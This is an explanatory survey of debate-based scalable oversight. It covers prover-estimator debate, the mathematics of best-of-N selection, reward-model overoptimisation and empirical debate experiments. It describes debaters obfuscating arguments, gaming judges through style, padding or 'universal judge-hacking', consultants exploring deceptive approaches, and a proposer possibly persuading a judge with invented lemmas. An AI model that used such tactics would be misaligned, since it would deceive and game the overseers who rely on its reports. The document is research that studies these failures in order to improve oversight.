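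The debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often obfuscation succeeds. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Because the debaters were people, the experiment also does not show whether a language model would learn to obfuscate if trained to win.

### Prover–estimator debate

One solution is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that the judge can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols of this kind, in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

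Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to dividing up claims but no longer require the opponent to find the error. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice is more likely to receive a small initial reward if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
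2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The scoring compares Bob's probability for the claim with the one that his subclaim probabilities imply. Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses in proportion if she predicted the wrong direction. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.
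5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. In the final round, the judge's own answer replaces Bob's subclaim probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his doubts about the main claim. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error is at most one point. Alice gains very little because she cannot find a large error in Bob's probabilities.

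Alice does better when she is honest. If Bob denies a true claim, either his later probabilities contradict his denial or he keeps lying until the judge settles the final claim. The available reward grows each round, so Alice gains more by catching him than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect at least a known minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful. They also prove that for every Alice there is a Bob, using comparable computation, who limits her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. For example, an Alice who is right 70% of the time can earn only about 70% of the honest minimum. Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. The max–min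 objective has the same order of play.

The guarantee for honest arguments requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 indispensable steps has ρ = 100, because an error in any step is enough to break it. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.)

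Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments, even when her answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful without rewarding false answers. Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims, and Bob must know about as much as she does. Irving says this last condition would not hold if Alice were a stronger model, in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Self-play helps here because the same model plays both roles.

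In the same discussion, Barnes argues that the protocol does not solve her original examples, which required telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because it rejects both. She reads the stability condition as excluding any argument in which every step has to be correct. But she thinks the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. The protocol's usefulness depends on how often models can do this, which the theory does not settle.

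The proofs show that a suitable Bob exists, but they don't provide a way to train Bob. The procedure they use needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models. They trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on QuALITY questions, using stronger commercial models as the judge. Bob learned from feedback on the accuracy of his probabilities, and Alice learned through reinforcement learning. Neither improved reliably. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's outputs barely differed from those of the untrained model. In a sample debate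 from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not find an equilibrium even when the incentives there are good. They deny that scale alone explains the training failure, but they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations. They did not measure obfuscation, and their prover learned almost nothing, so it could not have tested the protocol's defence against obfuscation.

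## How best-of-N selection amplifies what the judge rewards

Guan and Hou's debaters barely changed during training, so their experiment could show little about how a judge's reward changes arguments. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to learn. Whatever raises the judge's score, whether better evidence or more padding, becomes more common among the selected arguments.

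### The selection formula

Suppose an experimenter ranks a pool of *K* candidate arguments by the judge's score, from 1 (lowest) to *K* (highest). The experimenter then draws *n* of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the best. The best has rank *k* or lower only if every draw does, which has a probability of (*k*/*K*)^*n*. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below *k* leaves the chance of keeping candidate *k*:

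P(*k*) = (*k*/*K*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*K*)^*n*.

In four draws with replacement from ten candidates, the top candidate wins 34% of the time, the second 25% and the third 17%. The bottom five together win 6% of the time. Without replacement, the top candidate would win 40% of the time, but the difference is small when the pool is much larger than the number of draws.

With the formula, Arcadia Alignment can generate one pool of 50 answers per question and calculate the result of selection at any *n*, instead of sampling new answers for each *n*. The top answer in such a pool is selected 18% of the time at *n* = 10 and 33% at *n* = 20.

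Only the ranking matters, so a judge that slightly prefers one argument has the same effect as one that strongly prefers it. But if the judge only answers yes or no, many candidates tie and selection cannot separate them. Arcadia Alignment therefore scores each answer by the probability the judge gives to the word "yes" relative to "no".

### How far selection moves a model

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the selected outputs differ from the original model's. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each selected output, then average over those outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

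Consider an output that scores higher than a share *u* of everything the model might write. Best-of-N multiplies its probability by N*u*^(N−1). At N = 16, the highest-scoring output becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle of the range becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the kept outputs gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

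*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is exact when scores vary continuously and no output repeats, and nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a judge that prefers 1. Selection can at most make the model output 1 every time, a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. Two debate speeches almost never match word for word, so the formula works well for them. It can badly overstate the divergence for a model that only picks between two short answers.

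Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-N output beats a fresh output from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as scored by the judge that selected it. That limit is 94% at N = 16 and 99% at N = 100.

### When style dilutes quality and when it replaces it

All of these figures are the same whether the judge rewards truth or length. What happens to the quality of the arguments depends on how quality and score are related, as an invented example shows. Let the judge's score *S* be the sum of an argument's quality *Q* and its persuasive style *T*, both normally distributed, with quality having a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so a judge that scored quality alone would raise it by 1.77. With style in the score, the average gain in quality is

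1.77 × Cov(*Q*, *S*)/SD(*S*),

where the covariance measures how far quality and score rise together.

| Style in the judge's score (N = 16) | Gain in score | Gain in style | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of quality, standard deviation 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Independent of quality, standard deviation 2 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| Correlation of −0.7 with quality, standard deviation 2 | 2.62 | 3.10 | −0.48 |

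When style is independent of quality, some of the improvement in score comes from style. Quality accounts for half of the variance in the score in the top row and a fifth in the middle row, and for the same shares of the improvement. Selecting from more candidates still produces better arguments, but only part of the increase in score reflects better quality.

In the bottom row, more style tends to mean lower quality, and selection makes the arguments worse. This could happen if rhetoric takes up space that evidence needs, or if a proposer writes most confidently when it has failed to solve the problem. Quality falls whenever the correlation between style and quality, multiplied by style's standard deviation, is below −1. If that standard deviation is 2, the correlation has to be below −0.5, and if it is 1, no correlation is low enough. A developer who saw only the scores would have no warning,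 because they rise more in the bottom row than in the top one.

A larger N makes each of these effects bigger but never changes its direction. Quality can rise and then fall as N grows only if the relation between score and quality changes among the highest scores. Suppose a judge scores outputs exactly by quality, except that one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it an enormous score whatever its quality. The average gain in quality is then 1.74 at N = 16 and 2.27 at N = 100, but only 1.37 at N = 1,000, where there is a 63% chance that at least one sample contains the phrase.

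Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a more general version of this danger in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than in, say, a normal distribution. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, even if training penalises KL divergence. With light-tailed error, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. This second result depends on how the error relates to quality, since the style in the bottom row of the table is light-tailed and still does harm.

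The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed error. A language-model judge that a particular phrase can fool might not.

### Overoptimisation before debate

The classic measurements of this rise and fall used ordinary answers to instructions rather than debates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive. This "gold" model scored the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as better. Smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, learned to predict these labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. In debate training,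 the judge corresponds to the proxy and the truth to the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain *R*:

- Best-of-N: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or an N of about 150. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

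They attribute part of the shortfall to independent noise, which dilutes the gain as in the top two rows of the table. They think the eventual fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy saw in training, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. They do not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models that could. A debater told to convince a judge is closer to such a model, so the fitted curves are a poor guide to where debate training will peak.

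*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not describe the relationship with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They report that the peak gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement takes many times more data. For their smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fits about as well. Debate researchers mostly prompt their judges instead of training them on comparisons, so the law can't be used to predict how far anyone can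 safely optimise against such a judge.

Their theory also gives an upper limit on how much quality can improve at a given KL divergence. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gain cannot exceed √(2·KL). For best-of-16, where the divergence is 1.84 nats, the limit is 1.92, and selection with a perfect judge gains 1.77. So when best-of-N produces poor arguments, the cause is usually the judge's scores and not the selection method.

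Researchers have tried to correct for this in several ways. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score must eventually make outputs worse, and adjusts the strength of selection to stop short of that point. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers, and reports that performance improves steadily as N grows, whereas with standard best-of-N it rises and then falls. This method would not obviously help against a judge that rewards padding, because padded answers are common. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses randomly among the high scorers, favouring the highest, and finds a modest benefit in robot-control models.

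### Whether best-of-N can stand in for training

Best-of-N selection takes far fewer resources than reinforcement learning, and debate researchers have used it to predict what training would do. Participants in an online discussion of the 2024 experiments, in which Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive, disagreed about whether it can. One reader had expected the debaters to learn from the judge's gradient, which is calculated from inside the judge and shows which changes would raise the score, and thought that results from selection alone would generalise much less far. Another participant called best-of-N a really good approximation of reinforcement learning fine-tuning. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, considered it a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training", but expected real training to apply much more pressure and produce a wider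 spread of Elo ratings.

Best-of-N and ordinary reinforcement learning both use only the judge's scores, not its gradient. They differ in how strongly they can optimise for those scores and in which behaviours they can reach.

Arcadia Alignment argues that selection shows the direction training will take. A single training step changes the weights only slightly, so its effect on the model's arguments is hard to see, but selection shows the favoured arguments immediately. The group also argues that selection applies enough pressure to be informative, since proposers' win rates rise by more than 20 percentage points as N grows, and accuracy in some settings is already falling at N = 10.

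Suppose a model learns to reproduce its own best-of-4 outputs exactly, then does the same with its new outputs, for ten rounds against an unchanging judge. It ends up with the distribution that best-of-N selection from the original model would give at N = 4^10, or about a million. On any one question, this idealised training therefore shifts the model's outputs in the same direction as a single round of selection, but further.

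Training can change a model's arguments much more than best-of-N selection can. Best-of-N makes any particular output at most N times as likely, so a trick that appears in one output in a million will appear in at most 16 in a million at N = 16, and an experimenter will almost certainly miss it. Training can lead the model to the same trick gradually. If slightly more emphatic arguments win, the model writes more of them, and some of the new ones are more emphatic still. After many updates, it may regularly write arguments that the original model would almost never have produced.

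In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a related limit. Ideally, it multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, so an output that was impossible stays impossible. But the factor can be much larger than N. If one output's reward is 10λ higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 22,000. Aouad and colleagues found that this kind of reweighting follows the same scaling law as best-of-N. They calculated it from samples of the original model, however, so they did not test what happens when training changes the weights.

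Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, which makes divergence a poor measure for comparing the two. The methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

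Best-of-N selection also treats every question separately, so it cannot show a model forming a habit. A debater can confidently claim to have found a fatal error in any debate, while the evidence that wins one debate is usually useless in the next. In training, every debate updates the same weights, so a reusable trick can spread to every debate. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training may select for such "universal judge-hacking" and that its method would not detect it. Kenton and colleagues saw such a habit in early training runs without word limits, where critiques grew much longer and the critic came to win almost every debate.

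Random error in the judge's scores does more harm in best-of-N than in training. Best-of-N favours arguments that the judge happened to overrate, which lowers quality as much as favouring a style unrelated to quality does. In training, these errors mostly average out. Best-of-N can therefore exaggerate the harm a noisy judge would do in training and understate the harm from a biased one.

Other methods that leave the weights unchanged have different limitations. Researchers can run ordinary debates and check whether the judge's verdicts match the truth, but this measures the judge's accuracy only at the start of training. They can also have a model revise its prompt or learn from earlier debates placed in its context. This may uncover strategies that repeated sampling would miss, but the model learns by a different mechanism from reinforcement learning and may settle on different strategies.

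Arcadia Alignment regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a debate protocol to work in training. The claim of necessity seems too strong. A protocol could fail under best-of-N because the original model almost never writes a good critique, and still succeed once training has taught the model to write them. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, report that the main benefit of debate emerged during training.

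## Best-of-N with debaters assigned to opposite answers

Early attempts to help judges through debate on QuALITY mostly failed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that one-turn and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, including half of New York University's debate team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues obtained a clear benefit with language models and used best-of-N selection to test whether the benefit would last as the debaters became more persuasive.

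### Selecting the most persuasive speech

Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote their speeches without seeing each other's. Khan and colleagues selected every speech in four steps:

1. The debater reads the story and the transcript so far, then writes N candidate speeches of up to 150 words.
2. Software removes the debater's private reasoning and marks which quotations match the story.
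3. A preference model, which scores candidates in the judge's place, reads each candidate next to a stock reply: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong."
4. The candidate that makes the preference model most confident in the debater's answer enters the debate.

The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge. It had no access to the story or the correct answer, so it could only select arguments that would convince a judge with the same information.

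In a second method, critique-and-refinement, a critic that can read the story writes several critiques of a speech, which mostly suggest better quotations. A preference model picks the most helpful critique, and the debater uses it to revise the speech. This made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N did. GPT-4-Turbo selecting from four candidates won 57% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo revising with the best of 16 critiques. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models are better at recognising a good argument than at writing a useful critique.

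### The tournament

The researchers built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, varying the number of candidates (up to 32) and critiques (up to 16). Each debater played four opponents, and the tournament paired debaters with similar records to make the matches informative. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters swapped sides on each one.

Selection made a large difference at first. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model without selection in 77% of debates, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 did so in 60%. GPT-4-Turbo did not improve beyond 16 candidates, although the best-of-32 version also sampled more randomly, which may have made its candidates worse. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than either method of optimisation.

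Elo ratings put these win rates on a single scale. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two further ratings, *C* for defending correct answers and *I* for defending incorrect ones. If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, debater 1 should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*I*₂ − *C*₁)/400)).

When a debater faces a copy of itself, this probability is the judge's accuracy, and it depends only on the gap between the ratings *C* and *I*. For example, a gap of 200 points gives an accuracy of 76%. If selection raised both ratings equally, accuracy would stay the same.

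The more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when it defended the correct answer. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

GPT-4-Turbo both selected the speeches and judged the debates, so its accuracy might not have been typical of other judges. To check this, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates. They were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but they were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This trend was weaker when GPT-4-Base selected the speeches and GPT-4-Turbo judged them.

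Human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16, which had a rating of 141. The weaker debaters were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated 79 and −60. People did about equally well with these two despite the 139-point difference, so ratings from model judges may not predict what persuades people. The weaker debaters argued about different questions than GPT-4-Turbo did, which makes the comparison less exact.

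### Why consultancy went the other way

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection for both debaters and consultants.

| Help available to the judge | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between knowing nothing about the story and being able to read it. The human results for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% human baseline comes from a separate experiment, with 480 verdicts on 24 questions.

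Khan and colleagues found that as selection became stronger, consultants won more often but the judge became less accurate, because selection helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones. If the judge accepts correct consultants with probability *c* and incorrect ones with probability *w*, the consultants' win rate is (*c* + *w*)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (1 + *c* − *w*)/2. For example, suppose selection raises *c* from 80% to 85% and *w* from 60% to 75%. The win rate rises from 70% to 80%, while accuracy falls from 60% to 55%.

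They suggest that the cause was the models' earlier training with human feedback, which left the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. Incorrect consultants therefore had more room to improve, and selection may have let them explore deceptive approaches.

This explains the consultancy result, but it probably doesn't explain why the debates differed, because the same models took part in both and selection worked in much the same way. In the first round of a debate, each candidate faced only the stock reply, so the preference model selected a speech almost as it would in consultancy. A more likely reason for the difference is that a debate judge also read the other side's best evidence, and a misleading quotation is less convincing next to one that contradicts it.

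The human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of an incorrect consultant, who typically quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would refute it. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the correct debater had used evidence poorly, often overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. (A verdict could have several causes.)

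Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by four percentage points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy. Voting corrects random errors, so this suggests that more of the errors in consultancy were systematic.

### What changed in the speeches

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters quoted the story more accurately. They used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. Both best-of-N and critique-and-refinement increased the average number of verified quotations. In this setting, speeches were persuasive partly because they included evidence that software had checked.

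The analysis covered quotation and word counts but not tone, so it cannot show whether the selected speeches also became more emphatic, evasive or dismissive of the opponent.

To find out how much the quotations mattered, the researchers compared debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations helped the incorrect side more than the correct side, which lowered accuracy. Of the 16 human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

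Marking quotations as verified only helps if the judge takes the marks into account. With the first judge prompts, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. GPT-4-Turbo discounted unverified quotations only after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, and model judges still sometimes believed them.

Extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. In debates of up to six rounds, accuracy was highest after one or two, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, it dropped considerably after the second. This happened even though real exchange seemed to need at least three rounds, enough for a debater to open, criticise its opponent and answer the opponent's criticism.

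Kenton and colleagues think these results show a weakness of QuALITY as a test of debate. If one round is enough, pointing out flaws in the opponent's case may not help much, although that is one of the main reasons to use debate. If quotations alone work best, the software that checks them may help judges more than the arguments do. They also doubt that people supervising highly capable AI would have a comparable tool. But the debaters' lack of skill may partly explain the results. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had not responded adequately to its opponent.

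### Limits of the design

None of the 20 debaters had been trained to win debates. In a side experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to imitate winning human debaters, but it performed worse than Claude 2.0. Best-of-16 changes the distribution of a single speech by at most about 1.84 nats, so the positive trend was observed only under moderate optimisation pressure.

The experiment also used a word limit and verified quotations, which blocked two of the easiest ways to exploit the judge. Because GPT-4-Turbo is biased towards length, selection without a word limit would probably have produced longer speeches whether or not they were better. Without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

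The models had also been trained to be honest, so a debater defending a wrong answer sometimes conceded. These concessions made the judge more accurate even if the debate had exposed nothing. For this reason, the researchers chose their prompts by how often debaters won rather than by judge accuracy. They also used the most tempting wrong answer to each question, because it was easier to defend. Models trained only to be helpful might have defended the wrong answers more effectively, and it is unclear whether the results would hold for models trying to deceive the judge.

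### Tasks where the judge has all the information

Khan and colleagues found little benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting the model on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Claude 2 did not benefit from judging GPT-4 debaters either, even though they were more capable.

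Kenton and colleagues studied this problem on a larger scale at Google DeepMind, with nine tasks and about five million model outputs. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In five others, the debaters and judge had the same information, and the subjects included mathematics, logic and science. The last task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides and also served as a judge, as did Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small model Gemma 7B.

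Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but not always more accurate than when they answered alone. When a text was hidden from them, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though less than reading the text would have. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, had no significant effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

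Kenton and colleagues used a weaker form of selection. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four candidates for each speech and chose the one it considered most persuasive, comparing them directly instead of using a stock reply. It made this choice regardless of which model judged the debate. They used this method partly because they could not get the model's probabilities and partly because they expected it to be the strongest judge of persuasiveness. Best-of-4 appeared to raise the debater's Elo rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy, which they call a mildly negative sign for debate training.

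To compare persuasiveness more broadly, they rated five debaters: four different models without selection, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. All five did better when defending the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On tasks with nothing hidden, debaters' ratings and judges' accuracy varied less, and the advantage of defending the truth showed no clear trend. However, the debaters in this comparison gave only opening speeches and never answered each other, so it provides little evidence about whether more skilled debaters are better at exposing an opponent's errors.

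### When the model chooses its own answer

In training, a model might argue for wrong answers it believes rather than wrong answers it was assigned. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at debates and consultancies in which a model happened to defend the answer it would have chosen itself. They call these *open debate* and *open consultancy*. The model's own answer was correct 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden text, 84% on text-only tasks without one, and 71% on the task with images.

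A lone consultant usually convinced the judge, even when its answer was wrong. With an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its correct ones. Debate would therefore be less likely than consultancy to reward the model's existing mistakes.

In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger, who proposed open consultancy, objected that the method is meant to reveal what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. He wanted to know whether a model that usually knows the answer would argue for what it believes if it were trained to be as convincing as possible. The paper's experiments could not test this because they did not train the models.

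### Why the trend weakened

Kenton and colleagues suggest that debaters matter more when the judge depends on them for information. On QuALITY, a debater that finds better quotations gives the judge more evidence. When the judge already has all the information, it can rely on its own answer, and better speeches may change few verdicts.

Faulty reasoning by the judge can also lead to wrong verdicts. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. In half of the 12 TruthfulQA errors they examined, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging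 debates, and they propose training judges specifically for the task.

These explanations are plausible, but the comparison with Khan and colleagues does not isolate them, because the two studies also differed in their debaters, their selection methods and the number of rounds they used to measure persuasiveness.

A smaller replication on mathematics found the same weakness. It used grade-school word problems and 100 generated wrong answers, each with a worked solution. Seven models debated for a single turn in front of four judges. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat the judge answering alone, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. The experiment varied the models and did not use best-of-N, so it tests the link between persuasiveness and accuracy but not the effect of selection.

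The ratings also depended on the judge. Both OpenAI judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first and Llama 2 7B last, while neither Llama judge did. If judges favour models related to themselves, an Elo rating partly measures how closely a debater resembles its judge.

### Later tests

Khan and colleagues ran their main experiments in December 2023 and January 2024. The strongest models today are far more capable than the ones they used, so their figures are not estimates of how accurate debate would be now.

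Later work has mostly changed the design instead of repeating it with newer models. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, for instance, used newer debaters but did not hide a text from the judge or select speeches. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. Arcadia Alignment did use best-of-N selection, but with a proposer that chooses its own answer.

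## Best-of-N with a proposer and a critic

When debaters defend assigned answers, best-of-N selection can only change how well they argue. If the proposer writes its own answer, selection also changes which answer it gives, so experimenters can check whether winning over the judge leads to better answers. Arcadia Alignment ran this test on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. It varied selection strength separately for each role to find out how much of any improvement comes from having a critic at all and how much from making the critic stronger.

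### Selecting critiques first and answers second

Khan and colleagues scored each candidate speech against a stock reply. Arcadia Alignment scores each answer against real critiques, working backwards from the end of the debate:

1. The proposer writes 50 answers to a question.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each answer.
3. A weaker model judges every pairing of answer and critique, and gives the probability that the answer is correct.
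4. For each answer, best-of-M selection favours the critiques that lower this probability most. The answer's score is the average probability over the critiques that selection would keep.
5. Best-of-N selection then favours the answers with the highest scores.
6. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected answer is correct.

Both selection steps use the single-player formula, with the ranking reversed for the critic. As M and N grow, the result approaches the max–min objective. When M is 1, the critic is static and all 50 critiques count equally.

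To include a rebuttal, the proposer also writes 20 replies to each critique, and selection starts with the replies that help the answer most. The debaters then produce more than 52,000 texts per question. These cost about $500 to generate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $3 to judge. Another turn would multiply the number of texts again, so the method is impractical for longer debates.

In this invented example, the proposer writes one right answer and one wrong one, and the critic writes three critiques of each. The judge scores an answer once after each critique, giving the right answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the wrong one 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. The 0.1 is low because only the third critique finds the error.

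| How the judge's scores are combined | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critique | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average over the three critiques | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Strongest critique only | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The judge alone picks the wrong answer. Averaging over the critiques is enough for best-of-N to favour the right one, and using the strongest critique instead widens the margin from 0.15 to 0.60.

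The result here depends heavily on averaging. If the judge read only one random critique of each answer, the wrong answer would score higher in five of the nine possible combinations and tie in one.

### What the critic and the rebuttal changed

The main experiments used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts. The questions came from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check every step). Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to answer yes or no without reasoning first and could not run the programs or check the proofs by machine.

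On LiveCodeBench, selecting answers against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge became harder to convince, and the answers that still convinced it were more often right. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1.

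On Lean, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose more steeply. Arcadia Alignment does not explain this, but the rebuttal prompt suggests a possible cause. If the critic says that a cited lemma does not exist, the prompt requires the proposer to state the lemma's actual name and form. A judge that cannot look the lemma up has to rely on the proposer's claim, so a confidently invented lemma may persuade it as well as a real one.

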